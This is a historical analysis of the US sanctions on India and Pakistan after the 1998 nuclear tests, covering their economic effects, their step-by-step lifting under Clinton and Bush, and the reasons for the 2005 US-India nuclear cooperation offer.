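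The sanctions' effect on the wider economy was much harder to determine, because investors had other reasons to leave. India's new government had taken office only two months before the tests. The Asian financial crisis, which began when Thailand devalued its currency in July 1997, had put many investors off developing countries. Some feared a war with Pakistan. Others disliked proposals to raise import tariffs and the June budget, which did little to restrain spending despite rising inflation.

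Morrow and Carriere looked first at money entering and leaving India. Between April and June 1998, net capital inflow was $4.2 billion lower than in the same quarter of 1997, a drop equal to about 1 percent of India's annual output and 4 percent of its investment. Morrow and Carriere did not try to measure the effect on economic growth, because lost investment takes a long time to show up there.

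Almost none of the drop came from aid. Foreign governments and the World Bank stopped making new commitments but kept paying out loans they had already agreed to, and a World Bank project loan usually takes four to eight years to pay out. Aid payments fell by only 5 percent over the full fiscal year, while private investment and commercial borrowing fell much more.

The $4.2 billion is therefore an upper limit on the sanctions' effect in that quarter, and the true effect was probably smaller. The quarter includes all of April, before the tests. The quarter used for comparison ended just before the Thai devaluation, so part of the difference must reflect the Asian crisis.

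To better estimate the effect of sanctions, Morrow and Carriere compared Indian share prices with an index of Asian markets that excluded India and Pakistan. A regional fall would lower both, so a gap between them probably reflected something specific to India. They then checked how the gap changed when news about sanctions arrived.

In the three days after the first tests, Indian shares fell 6 percent relative to the rest of Asia. They fell almost 10 percent more just after Washington announced the details of the sanctions on 18 June. In July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to allow credit for farm exports, and Indian shares rose about 12 percent relative to the other markets.

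These movements suggest that investors cared about sanctions, and traders told journalists the same. But on 19 June, one day after the American announcement, the rating agency Moody's downgraded India's debt. It mentioned the sanctions but mainly blamed slow economic reform, so we cannot attribute the whole June fall to the sanctions.

Indian shares fell about 27 percent between the tests and the end of 1998, compared with 4 percent in the rest of Asia, and they did not recover after the United States lifted most of the sanctions. Morrow and Carriere concluded that economic policy and the weakness of the governing coalition, not the sanctions, had caused most of the decline.

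The third measure was the price gap between Indian shares and the certificates representing them that foreigners could buy in London. The certificates normally cost about 10 percent more than the shares themselves because they saved buyers some tax and trading costs. Bad news about an Indian company or the Indian budget should lower both prices, so the gap shows more directly how keen foreigners were to hold Indian shares.

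Three days before the first test, the certificates traded at a 10.49 percent premium over the shares. Within two weeks of the tests the premium had fallen to about zero, and in mid-June, when Washington clarified the sanctions, the certificates became about 10 percent cheaper than the shares. The discount disappeared soon after the Senate vote on farm credit, and the premium rose above 5 percent once the United States had relaxed the sanctions. Fear of war can hardly explain a recovery that followed that vote, though it could explain some of the earlier fall.

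India could absorb the shock because it had $26 billion in foreign currency reserves at the end of April, enough for about six months of imports. In August the government sold special bonds to Indians living abroad and raised $4.2 billion, about as much as the quarter's shortfall. By October its reserves were higher than before the tests. Morrow and Carriere judged the overall effect marginal but not negligible, and thought it would have grown if the sanctions had lasted several years and begun to reduce World Bank payments.

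### Pakistan's much smaller reserves

Pakistan had $1.4 billion in reserves when it faced sanctions under the same American law. Morrow and Carriere say this covered about 90 days of imports, but the import figures in the Trade Commission's report imply closer to six or seven weeks. Pakistan also depended on the IMF, which had agreed in October 1997 to lend it $1.56 billion but had yet to pay out $1.2 billion of that.

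The United States had already ended most of its aid to Pakistan in 1990, so it had little left to cut under the Glenn Amendment. The damage came when the United States and other IMF shareholders blocked the remaining IMF payments to Pakistan. New private investment almost stopped. By mid-July the Pakistani rupee had lost 28 percent of its value on the open market, and Karachi shares had fallen 34 percent further than shares in the rest of Asia. A planned $1.5 billion rescue from Arab banks stalled because the lenders wanted Pakistan to settle with Washington and the IMF first. By early November reserves were down to $458 million.

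Pakistan's government made the crisis worse. On the day of its first tests, it froze foreign currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks, and Pakistanis working abroad stopped sending money home. The country had also been badly managed for a decade. Still, the difference from India is large. The two countries tested within three weeks of each other and faced the same coalition, but India did not need a quick loan from any of its members.

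The U.S. International Trade Commission was less sure that sanctions had hurt Pakistan much, noting that the United States was a small source of aid, trade and investment there and that the economy had grown by 5.4 percent in 1998. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the Commission looked mainly at American sanctions, while Morrow and Carriere counted the blocked IMF money. The Commission's growth figure also closely matches the one for the fiscal year ending in June 1998, nearly all of which came before the tests. For the following fiscal year, Pakistan's finance minister reported growth of 3.1 percent, about half the government's forecast, and blamed the sanctions.

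### The bill for American companies

The Commission had begun its study because a committee of the House of Representatives wanted to know what the sanctions were costing Americans. Its staff contacted 269 companies and trade associations. Of the 103 that replied, 43 said the sanctions had affected them or would if Washington reimposed the measures. The staff had deliberately looked for firms in industries where exports had dropped, so the survey cannot show how common such losses were.

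Companies reported mostly modest losses. Exporters of industrial machinery to India and Pakistan put theirs at $13 million to $15 million, and electronics firms at about $10 million. Many blamed their losses on being refused export licences. In November 1998 the Commerce Department had added 40 Indian organisations, along with many subsidiaries, to its Entity List, and exporters needed a special licence to sell even ordinary parts to the foreign organisations on that list. One distributor of resistors, capacitors and connectors said it was losing $1 million a year in sales, and Indian customers could easily buy the same parts from Europe, Canada, Japan or South Korea.

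Companies worried more about their reputation. Several told the Commission that foreign customers now saw American firms as unreliable suppliers because Washington might interrupt a contract at any time. The Commission could not quantify this effect. Trade figures show little immediate harm. American exports to India fell by 2.6 percent in 1998, while American exports worldwide fell by 1.3 percent. In the first quarter of 1999, exports to India were 22 percent higher than a year earlier.

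The Commission also used a computer model of world trade to estimate the cost of fully reimposing the American sanctions. The estimate was $320 million for India, about 0.1 percent of its output, and $161 million for the United States. The American loss would be about half of India's, but negligible relative to the much larger US economy.

Other estimates for India were higher. The Institute for International Economics, a Washington research group, added up the value of lost American programmes and got $554 million. The Indian government reportedly estimated $1.5 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of output. The trade model's figure is probably too low, since Morrow and Carriere found that most of the harm came from weaker investor confidence. But even the Indian government's figure is small for an economy that grew by 5.6 percent in 1998, slightly faster than the year before.

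The threat of sanctions may still have deterred some tests. R. Venkataraman, who was India's defence minister when Gandhi briefly approved a test, later said that international pressure had stopped the tests planned in 1983 and 1995. Morrow and Carriere wanted to keep the Glenn Amendment for this reason. They argued that a threat deters best when the government making it cannot easily back out, and warned that giving the president broad power to excuse India and Pakistan would make the threat less effective against the next country. They also expected sanctions to do more damage to a country that relied heavily on foreign investors, which India did not in 1998. India's nuclear scientists had reasoned in much the same way before the tests, and saw this as a reason to test soon.

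## July 1998 to 2001: how the sanctions were lifted

Only Congress could end the Glenn Amendment sanctions, and it began to loosen them within two months of India's first test in May 1998. By the end of 2001 the United States had dropped nearly all of them. India had still not signed the test ban treaty, accepted limits on its missiles or stopped making fissile material for weapons.

### Wheat for Pakistan

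The first relief from sanctions addressed a gap in the law. The Glenn Amendment exempted food from several of its penalties, but not from the one that ended government credit. According to Grimmett, the Justice Department had reportedly concluded that the Agriculture Department could no longer guarantee loans for food sales to India and Pakistan. This mattered because Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat and was about to hold an auction for 365,000 tonnes.

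In early July 1998 the Senate skipped its usual committee review and voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credits. The House agreed, and Clinton signed the bill on 14 July, the day before the auction closed. American farmers won the contract. The exemption covered India as well as Pakistan and ran until the end of September 1999. Congress also permanently exempted medicine and fertilizer but left all the other sanctions in place.

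In his account of these votes, the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, Asia specialist Robert Hathaway found hardly a word about non-proliferation in the House debate. Members talked about the markets American farmers might lose. Republican senator Mitch McConnell complained that cutting off sales would hurt Topeka, Kansas, and make no difference to dinner tables in Islamabad. Richard Lugar, another Republican, worried that sanctions could destabilize a Pakistan that now had nuclear weapons. Congress first weakened the sanctions to protect sales to Pakistan, and India benefited because the same law covered both countries.

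### The first Brownback amendment

The Senate's wheat bill would originally have let the president waive other sanctions too. Senator Glenn threatened to filibuster the bill, and its supporters removed that provision. On 15 July, while Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate approved a similar waiver power in an amendment from Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican who chaired the subcommittee on South Asia. An insider later conceded that the timing was not entirely a coincidence, though nobody had planned it.

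The amendment became law on 21 October 1998. For one year, Clinton could waive the sanctions on aid, government credit, bank loans and international lending. He still could not waive those on arms sales, military financing or exports of civilian goods with military uses.

Clinton announced in early November that he would use this power because India and Pakistan had made commitments about further testing, and he signed the formal waiver on 1 December. He allowed the Export-Import Bank and two smaller agencies that support American companies abroad to resume business in both countries. He also restored military training courses and waived the ban on bank loans, which had never taken effect.

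Clinton dropped American opposition to international loans supporting the IMF's rescue of Pakistan, because Pakistan was close to default. But India's World Bank loans for anything beyond basic human needs stayed frozen, and Vajpayee complained of discrimination.

The first waiver had little practical effect in India. *Piecemeal waivers* (2000), an article in the Indian news magazine Frontline, lists the results. Before Clinton visited India in March 2000, the Export-Import Bank had made one commitment, worth about $295 million, to help Jet Airways buy Boeing aircraft. The US government's investment insurer had insured a small American firm working on a hydropower station for $5 million. The third agency had paid for two feasibility studies at $300,000 each.

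### Who wanted the sanctions gone

Other exporters joined farmers in pushing for sanctions relief. India had been opening its economy since 1991, and American companies hoped to sell to its several hundred million middle-class consumers. Groups such as the U.S.-India Business Council lobbied members of Congress. Raymond Vickery, a former assistant secretary of commerce, writes in The Diplomat's *Looking Back* that aerospace was an even more important export industry for Kansas than wheat and strongly backed Brownback's legislation.

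Indian-Americans were also becoming more influential. Their number had risen from 387,000 in 1980 to about 1.2 million in 1997, and they had the highest income per head of any group in the country. They lived in nearly every congressional district and gave generously to both parties. Redistricting in 1992 had put many of them in the New Jersey district of Frank Pallone, a Democrat who had previously shown little interest in foreign policy. Pallone founded a House caucus on India, which by mid-1999 had 115 members, more than a quarter of the House. The caucus sent out talking points, found speakers for debates and lined up votes.

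Many members of Congress had doubts about unilateral sanctions in general, and in June 1998 the Senate set up an 18-member task force on them. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, said both parties felt that Congress had imposed too many sanctions without a clear way to end them. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Wrestles With South Asia Sanctions As Talbott Leads Diplomatic Follow-up* (1998) reports that McConnell, one of the task force's leaders, admitted he had been inconsistent in supporting sanctions in South Asia but opposing them in China. Others in Congress had begun to see India as a counterweight to China.

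The India caucus probably mattered less to the waivers than its size suggests. Many of its leading members kept quiet after the tests, and some privately proposed that the caucus condemn India. The Brownback amendments also helped Pakistan, which the caucus did not want to do. Hathaway explains that the administration therefore concentrated on the Senate. Negotiators from the two chambers then settled the final text, so the House never voted separately on relief for Pakistan.

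Vickery gives Indian-American lobbying more credit. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had said in May 1998 that India had most likely shot itself in the head. Vickery says that Swadesh Chatterjee, an Indian-American from Helms's home state of North Carolina, led a campaign with the Indian government to win him over. Helms complained in July that the Senate was rushing, but he let Brownback's amendment pass. The lobbying may well explain why opponents put up so little resistance, but it does not explain the first vote, which came days before a wheat auction.

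### What Washington asked for

While Congress was loosening the law, Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott sought concessions from India in return for sanctions relief. He and Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister in December 1998, first met in June 1998 and held 13 more rounds of talks, according to the Brookings Institution (2012). The State Department has since declassified many of Talbott's letters and memos.

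Talbott never planned to accept India as a full nuclear power. In his *Memo from Strobe Talbott to Sandy Berger* (1998), dated 4 June, he told Clinton's national security adviser that unless India and Pakistan gave up their weapons, the United States would have to keep them in "a kind of purgatory" that gave them reasons to behave well without rewarding them for testing.

The five recognised nuclear powers endorsed a list of conditions that day. Talbott reduced it to four for India, which he set out that August in *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh (Draft)* (Talbott, 1998):

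- sign and ratify the test ban treaty by September 1999;
- stop producing fissile material for weapons while governments negotiated a treaty to end production everywhere;
- develop no more than two types of nuclear-capable missile, build a limited number, and store warheads, missiles and launchers separately;
- adopt the export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and similar bodies, and stop opposing those groups.

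Talbott did not ask India to join the NPT or accept a ban on missile flight tests, although he told Singh that many people in Congress wanted both. He would accept a statement of Indian policy limiting its missiles instead of a treaty, and India could change that policy if its security got much worse.

### What India gave and refused

India moved furthest on testing. At Frankfurt in July 1998, Singh proposed that India first make a formal, unconditional pledge not to test again, and then ratify the test ban treaty by October 1999. *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh* (1998), dated 13 July, summarizes the offer. The pledge would be India's own decision, so it would fit India's claim to nuclear sovereignty. Singh hoped it would make the treaty less frightening to Indians.

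By the end of September, India and Pakistan had said they hoped to sign the treaty within a year. Clinton still cancelled a visit planned for November, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Clinton Decides Against Visiting India and Pakistan* (1998). The White House said the sanctions would stay until there was more progress.

India was also willing to discuss tighter export controls, but it would not limit its arsenal. The Americans softened their request on fissile material, asking India to stop production only if the other countries that had tested weapons did the same. Indian officials replied that they would give "serious attention" to initiatives that came out of treaty negotiations, which had barely begun. On missiles, the American embassy could not even get a clear answer about the role of the Prithvi, a land-based missile, in a recent military exercise.

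Singh told parliament that India could not fix its needs in advance because they would change with its security. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who reviewed Talbott's memoir, similarly argued in *Engaging India* that India could not accept a ceiling while it was unsure what it needed to deter China as well as Pakistan.

The first waiver did not soften India's position. *Memorandum to General Ralston, VCJCS, from Strobe Talbott* (1998), addressed to a senior American military officer, describes the two sides' meeting in Rome later that November. The Indian team barely acknowledged the waiver, complained about the frozen World Bank loans and the Entity List, and would not move on any of the four demands. Talbott concluded that "the Indians want out of the dog house on their terms, not ours".

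Talbott reported that senior American officials wanted a breakthrough on all four demands before easing sanctions further. He also worried about the effect of leniency toward India on countries that had stayed within the rules. South Korea might soon reconsider its decision not to build nuclear weapons, and Japan might do so later. He suspected that France was offering India a political and commercial partnership to replace what American sanctions had taken away, which French officials denied.

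On 28 December Talbott wrote again (*Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh*, 1998). He said some Indians seemed to believe that patience would bring more American concessions, and that if so, they were "quite wrong". He warned that without substantial progress, Clinton's power to waive sanctions would lapse.

### October 1999

The waiver power lapsed, but within days Congress replaced it with a broader, permanent one. Relations with India had improved that summer for reasons largely unrelated to Talbott's demands. Pakistani troops had seized mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and in July Clinton pressed Pakistan's prime minister to withdraw them. Indian officials had not expected Washington to take their side. Krepon considered the resulting trust central to the change in relations.

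Vajpayee had said India wanted only a "credible minimum deterrent", and American officials had asked what that meant. In mid-1999 India published a draft nuclear doctrine that proposed nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The Clinton administration condemned it, but support in Congress for lifting sanctions did not fall.

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Talbott had spent more than a year asking India to ratify. An Indian politician who favoured signing would have had to explain why India should accept a limit that American senators had rejected for a far larger arsenal. Krepon says the vote "cut the legs out" from under the effort to turn India's promise not to test into a binding commitment.

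Talbott had asked India to ratify by September 1999, and India had not even signed by then, so the Senate did not cause it to miss the deadline. Talbott believed that Singh sincerely wanted to sign but could not overcome opposition at home. Krepon thought this might be true, but suggested that Singh might instead have had orders to keep American hopes up while conceding nothing. The former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission had suggested that the largest of the 1998 tests went less well than India claimed. If that was true, India would have had good reason to stall. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

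Congress passed the second Brownback amendment the same month, as part of a defence spending bill. It let the president waive all the Glenn Amendment sanctions on India and Pakistan, with no time limit. To resume arms sales or sensitive exports, he had to certify to Congress that keeping the restriction would not serve American national security. Pakistan's army overthrew the government on 12 October, the day before the House took up the bill. According to Hathaway, only one member of Congress publicly questioned lifting sanctions on Pakistan at that moment.

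The bill became law on 25 October, and Clinton used the new power two days later. For India, he renewed the earlier waivers and added farm credits, an environmental programme and money to protect elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers. He kept the sanctions on arms sales, sensitive exports and most World Bank lending. Pakistan got less than India this time, with waivers only for bank loans and farm credits. The coup had also triggered a separate American law that cut off aid.

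### Fifty-one names and a presidential visit

In the second Brownback amendment, Congress also criticized the Entity List, which by then named nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organisations. It said the list should cover only those that directly and materially helped nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. This advice did not bind the administration. In December 1999 the Commerce Department announced that it would remove 51 names, but it did not publish the notice putting this into effect until 17 March 2000, just before Clinton arrived in India.

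The 51 organisations could now buy some sensitive goods if American officials approved each sale. Previously, officials had presumed they would refuse. Officials still had to consider licences separately for goods useful in nuclear or missile work, which made up about half of the controlled items. For organisations that stayed on the Entity List, the department said it would normally approve sales of ordinary goods. This had some value because the list had required licences even for these goods, though Frontline dismissed it as worthless on the grounds that such goods usually need no licence.

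Clinton's trip was the first by an American president in 22 years and the main reward Talbott had been able to offer. In September 1998, Talbott had warned in his *Memo from Strobe Talbott to Bruce Riedel* (1998) that even a brief stop in India would be a "freebie" for a country that had done nothing on non-proliferation. By March 2000, Clinton saw little point in waiting. According to the US State Department's *Cable, Secretary of State to the US Embassy New Delhi* (2000), India's foreign secretary, Lalit Mansingh, had asked that the visit avoid non-proliferation, and Talbott had refused.

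During the visit, Clinton's officials announced aid for clean energy and for reforming India's capital markets. William Daley, the commerce secretary, indicated that further relief depended on India signing the test ban treaty. Frontline pointed out that the United States had itself failed to ratify the treaty, and argued that the sanctions were costing India too little to affect whether it signed.

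### Bush lifts the rest

George W. Bush succeeded Clinton in January 2001. On 22 September, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, he waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan on national security grounds. The United States wanted India's help and, above all, Pakistan's, for a war in neighbouring Afghanistan. Pakistan was also under sanctions for its 1999 coup, and Congress let Bush waive those in October.

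The 2001 waiver repeated an earlier exception for Pakistan. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001) recounts that the United States cut off aid in 1979 because Pakistan was importing equipment to enrich uranium, then waived the penalty in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It imposed sanctions again in 1990, after the Soviet troops had left. India received the 2001 waiver without having signed the test ban treaty, although Daley had presented signing it as the condition for lifting sanctions eighteen months earlier.

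Bush's waiver ended the Glenn Amendment restrictions on arms sales, sensitive exports and World Bank loans. It did not reopen nuclear trade, because the Atomic Energy Act and the Nuclear Suppliers Group still required full-scope safeguards, as they had before the 1998 tests. Talbott had told Singh in his December 1998 letter that these obligations would limit nuclear cooperation even if India met all four of his demands.

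### Bargaining or retreat

Hathaway called the second Brownback amendment "a stunning retreat" from Congress's long reliance on penalties, but American officials described the waivers as a bargaining tool. The Senate approved the first waiver power in July 1998 to give Clinton more flexibility in persuading India and Pakistan to accept non-proliferation rules. An early draft of the 1999 law would have suspended the sanctions for five years. The State Department preferred the final version, which let the president decide when to lift the sanctions, because it expected this to help him in negotiations.

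Some of the record supports the officials. Talbott told Singh that the first waiver was a response to Vajpayee's promises on testing, and Clinton kept India's World Bank loans frozen for the rest of his presidency. But India had already made its main promises on testing by the end of September 1998, and on 30 September the White House said it could not lift sanctions without more progress. Clinton announced the waiver less than six weeks later. The clearest change in between was that Congress had given him the power to waive the sanctions.

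The later steps fit the bargaining account less well. Talbott had insisted on progress on all four demands, and Krepon concluded that the administration achieved none of them. India still received a presidential visit, a shorter Entity List and finally an end to the sanctions. Talbott said in Asia Society's *Interview with Strobe Talbott* that Indian "steadfastness or stubbornness" had prevailed over American persuasiveness.

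Clinton's officials probably intended to bargain, but they had little to bargain with, because India could bear the sanctions and could see that Congress wanted to end them. The United States kept some leverage over testing, where India had conceded most, because under the 1999 law another Indian nuclear test would automatically cancel the waivers.

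## 2001 to July 2005: why Washington offered nuclear cooperation

After Bush lifted the last of the sanctions in 2001, India could buy American weapons but still could not buy a reactor or the uranium to run one, because it would not accept full-scope safeguards. In July 2005 Bush promised to try to change the American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) rule that required these safeguards. By then India needed foreign uranium much more than it had in 1998.

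### A country short of uranium

Nuclear power produced less than 3 percent of India's electricity in 2005, according to *U.S.-India Bilateral Agreements in 2005* (Kronstadt, 2005). The government wanted to raise nuclear capacity from under 3,000 megawatts to 20,000 by 2020. India had a long record of missing such targets, and now it lacked enough fuel even for its existing reactors. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment reported in *Faulty Promises* (Perkovich, 2005) that operators had cut reactor output to save uranium. Indian ore was so poor that fuel made from it cost six to seven times as much as imported fuel.

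Ashley Tellis, a former adviser to the American ambassador in Delhi, put India's uranium reserves at about 70,000 tonnes in *India as a New Global Power* (Tellis, 2005). That would support roughly 10,000 megawatts of heavy-water reactors, half of India's nuclear power target for 2020.

India's scientists had a three-stage plan for getting by without imports, using the country's large deposits of thorium. Thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction, but when it absorbs neutrons it turns into uranium-233, which can. In the first stage, heavy-water reactors would make plutonium. In the second, "breeder" reactors would burn the plutonium and convert thorium into uranium-233, which would fuel the third stage's reactors. By 2005 India had one small experimental breeder, of 13 megawatts. Perkovich wrote that no outside observer thought the plan viable, and both he and Tellis worried about the huge stocks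 of plutonium it would create.

The Tarapur reactors ran on enriched uranium, which India had separate trouble obtaining. China, which had not yet joined the NSG, supplied some after the group tightened its rules in 1992. Russia took over in 2001, citing a safety exception to those rules. The Bush administration publicly told Russia to cancel the deliveries, and Russia suspended them in December 2004. Seven months later, Bush promised to help India find fuel for the same reactors.

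### A cautious partnership

Bush and Vajpayee agreed in November 2001 to cooperate more widely, and in January 2004 they announced the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership. It covered civilian nuclear energy, civilian space programmes, high-technology trade and missile defence. The United States would relax its export restrictions in stages, and in return India would tighten its own export controls and keep American goods out of its weapons programmes.

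Talbott had asked Jaswant Singh for much more in 1998. Tellis attributes the change to three beliefs among Bush's senior officials. They thought India would keep its nuclear weapons as long as China and Pakistan had theirs. They also thought India's weapons did not threaten the United States and might be useful to it in Asia. And they considered a leak of Indian weapons technology to terrorists or a hostile government more dangerous than the Indian arsenal. Bush also disliked the test ban treaty, so he had little reason to press India to sign it.

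The partnership produced hardly any nuclear trade, because the administration would change only its own policies, not American law or the NSG's rules. It offered safety equipment for the four of India's fourteen operating power reactors that were under safeguards. Tellis called most of this equipment trivial and said India could make or buy it at home. Non-proliferation officials in the State Department blocked a proposal to sell parts for those reactors' steam systems. Trade in other technology opened up more. The Commerce Department had already cut the number of Indian organisations on its Entity List from 159 to 16 in 2001, and in September 2004 it removed the headquarters of India's space agency.

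In May 2004 Indian voters replaced Vajpayee's coalition with one led by the Congress Party. The new prime minister, Manmohan Singh (no relation to Jaswant Singh), was an economist and former finance minister. He kept the partnership going.

### The decision of March 2005

Condoleezza Rice, Bush's new secretary of state, visited Delhi on 16 March 2005. Nicholas Burns, one of her under secretaries, later said she had proposed on that visit that the two countries "vault ahead", according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation*.

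Nine days later Bush telephoned Singh to say that the United States would sell F-16 fighter aircraft to Pakistan for the first time in fifteen years. That same day, American officials told reporters about a new plan to help India become "a major world power in the 21st century". One added that they understood the implications, "including military implications" (China Daily, 2005). Singh said he was greatly disappointed about the aircraft, but his government otherwise responded mildly. Tellis thought this was because Indian officials were waiting to see what they would get.

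Very few people worked on the nuclear offer. Perkovich names Rice, Burns and Philip Zelikow, Rice's counselor, as the main American officials. He says they limited consultation with other departments, Congress and allies because they expected a longer review to weaken the plan. Britain, France, Germany and Japan heard about the agreement by telephone the day after it was concluded. In April, Rice had conceded in an interview that nuclear cooperation with India would have "quite serious" implications for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Even Tellis, the plan's most detailed public advocate, wrote that July that he saw no clear sign the administration had the will or the ability to carry it out.

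### The strategic case

Robert Joseph, the State Department's senior arms control official, presented the public case to senators in November 2005. In *Hearing on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative* (Joseph, 2005), he described India as a rising democratic power that shared American aims on terrorism, the spread of weapons and stability in Asia, but he did not mention balancing China.

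Rice had been more direct as Bush's campaign adviser in 2000, when she called China a "strategic competitor" and wrote that India was "an element in China's calculation, and it should be in America's, too". Once the deal was public, a State Department spokesman denied that the United States had made it to influence China. But when Perkovich listed the assumptions of Rice, Burns and Zelikow, he put the need to balance Chinese power first.

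Tellis advised the administration to reject an arrangement in which India would put every reactor under safeguards and stop making fissile material for weapons, but keep what it already had. He argued that limiting India's arsenal would put India at a disadvantage against China and so damage American interests. He preferred to safeguard only the power reactors and let India go on making plutonium in its research reactors. He accepted that this clashed with universal non-proliferation rules, and argued that the United States should apply those rules selectively, according to how friendly and valuable each country was.

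Perkovich doubted that India would take on that role. India had refused to send troops to Iraq, and he found it hard to imagine its parliament supporting direct military involvement in a war over Taiwan. He thought India would benefit most from good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

American officials also expected India to become a large market. Pentagon officials reportedly thought it might buy up to $5 billion of conventional arms, and General Electric, which had built Tarapur, could hope to sell fuel there again. Tellis expected India to have one of the world's five largest economies before 2050. But commerce probably had little effect on the timing of the offer, since Burns said American industry "never figured in the negotiations".

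The third argument was India's record on proliferation, which Burns called "exceptional" because India had not sold its weapons technology. Pakistan's had reached Libya, Iran and North Korea. But the Bush administration had imposed proliferation sanctions on Indian companies or individuals six times, including on two nuclear scientists under a law about Iran. Sharon Squassoni, who wrote the 2006 edition of the congressional report that Kerr later updated, still judged that most of the evidence supported the claim of restraint.

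Tellis argued that the United States should reward this restraint to make it last. Export controls cost India money and mainly protect other countries, so a government that gained nothing from them might eventually enforce them less strictly. Perkovich replied that a UN Security Council resolution already required every state to have such controls. Tellis could fairly have answered that a legal duty does not guarantee enforcement. But India had kept its technology to itself for decades without this reward, which weakens the case that it needed one.

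None of these arguments explains why the offer had to be nuclear. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, suggested supporting India's bid for a permanent seat on the Security Council instead. Burns told senators that India had made nuclear cooperation the central issue. India also wanted the seat, but Bush did not offer to support its bid.

### What Bush and Singh promised

In *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh, 2005), issued in Washington on 18 July 2005, Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should enjoy the same benefits as other such states. This wording avoided the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon state", and Burns told reporters the next day that the United States was not recognising India as one. India's foreign secretary, Shyam Saran, said India had been granted the same rights "for all practical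 purposes", as quoted in *A Nuclear Triumph for India* (Rajkumar, 2005).

Bush promised to:

- work towards full civil nuclear cooperation with India;
- ask Congress to adjust American laws and policies;
- work with allies to adjust international rules, and encourage them to consider fuel for Tarapur quickly;
- consult other governments about admitting India to two research projects, one on nuclear fusion and one on advanced reactors.

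He could promise only to try, because Congress would have to exempt India from several parts of the Atomic Energy Act, and the NSG, which then had 45 members, would have to make its own exception.

Singh made seven commitments in return.

| Singh's commitment | India's position before July 2005 |
|---|---|
| Separate civilian and military nuclear facilities in phases, and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA | New as a commitment |
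| Voluntarily place civilian facilities under safeguards | New for most facilities; safeguards covered 4 of 14 working power reactors |
| Sign an Additional Protocol for civilian facilities | New |
| Continue the testing moratorium | Policy since the 1998 tests |
| Work with the United States towards a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | Existing policy, though India kept producing |
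| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it, and support efforts to limit its spread | Existing policy on India's own exports |
| Control exports by law, and follow the guidelines of the NSG and of a similar group for missile technology | Already under way; parliament had passed a new law in May |

Squassoni noted that the Indian embassy described everything on the list except the safeguards commitments as existing policy. Even the separation of facilities was an old idea. According to *Good Day for India?*, a commentary from the Delhi defence institute IDSA, the nuclear scientist Raja Ramanna had suggested it almost twenty years earlier, and Vajpayee's government had proposed a similar bargain to Clinton's officials.

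Repeating a policy to another government can still make it harder to abandon. Joseph argued that the moratorium now carried more weight because American cooperation would depend on it. The commitment on fissile material was weaker. Bush and Singh agreed to pursue a treaty together, but negotiations on it had stalled. Since the summer of 2004, the United States had also insisted that the treaty contain no provisions for verifying compliance, a position India opposed.

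Of Talbott's four demands from 1998, India had now largely met only the one on export controls.

The new commitments also left India considerable discretion, because India would decide which facilities counted as civilian. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh in Parliament on his Visit* (Singh, 2005), delivered on 29 July, Singh said twice that nothing in the agreement limited the weapons programme. He also said India would ensure that all restrictions on it had been lifted before it placed civilian facilities under safeguards. Burns had said that American companies could trade once India had taken its steps, so each government expected the other to go first.

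Singh also had critics at home. Vajpayee objected that separating the facilities would be very expensive and could limit the future size of the arsenal. Left-wing parties thought Singh had given up too much of India's independence in foreign policy to Washington.

### The argument over fissile material

Perkovich's main objection was that India could go on making material for bombs. All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped, although China had not announced it. Singh had accepted "the same responsibilities and practices" as the leading nuclear countries, yet the agreement did not require India to stop. A "well-placed observer" told Perkovich that American officials had deliberately not asked for a halt and that they wanted a larger Indian arsenal to balance China's. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of what officials wanted, but it matches the advice Tellis had published.

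The uranium shortage made the objection more serious. India's mines supplied both its power stations and its weapons programme, so the shortage reportedly forced the government to choose between electricity and bombs. If India needed 100 tonnes of uranium for electricity and imported all of it, it could use 100 tonnes of its own for weapons. Even a complete account of the imported fuel would not prevent this. The NPT forbids the United States to help India make nuclear weapons "in any way", and several critics argued that the United States could be sure of complying only if India stopped producing material for weapons.

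Joseph told senators that the NPT allows trade with safeguarded facilities, which is true but does not address the substitution of one supply of uranium for another. His main reply was that the United States would keep encouraging India to stop production but would not insist, because demanding a halt, ratification of the test ban treaty or membership of the NPT would probably be a "deal-breaker". He thought the commitments India had made were better than none.

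Talbott's experience supports Joseph's view, since India had refused similar demands for two and a half years. But Talbott offered relief from sanctions that barely hurt India, whereas Bush offered uranium that its reactors badly needed. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, argued in 2006 testimony published by CSIS, a Washington research group, that the administration had failed to use this leverage and had given India nearly everything it wanted. He may well have been right that the administration could have struck a better bargain. But it did not make a halt a condition, so we cannot know whether India would have accepted one.

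### An exception or a new rule

Other critics worried more about the precedent. Miriam Rajkumar of the Carnegie Endowment wrote on 19 July that other governments would learn from the agreement that they could test nuclear weapons and wait for American opposition to fade. William Potter, a non-proliferation scholar whom Kronstadt cites, was among those who feared that France, Russia and China might relax their export rules for riskier buyers. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* made a similar point about Russia and China, and recommended general criteria instead of exceptions for named countries.

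Joseph answered that the United States would leave the NSG's full-scope safeguards rule and consensus procedure in place. It would ask members for a single exception for India, based on the country's energy needs, record and new commitments, and would not support an exception for any other country outside the NPT. This position could not bind other governments. Pakistan asked for nuclear cooperation of its own within a week of the joint statement.

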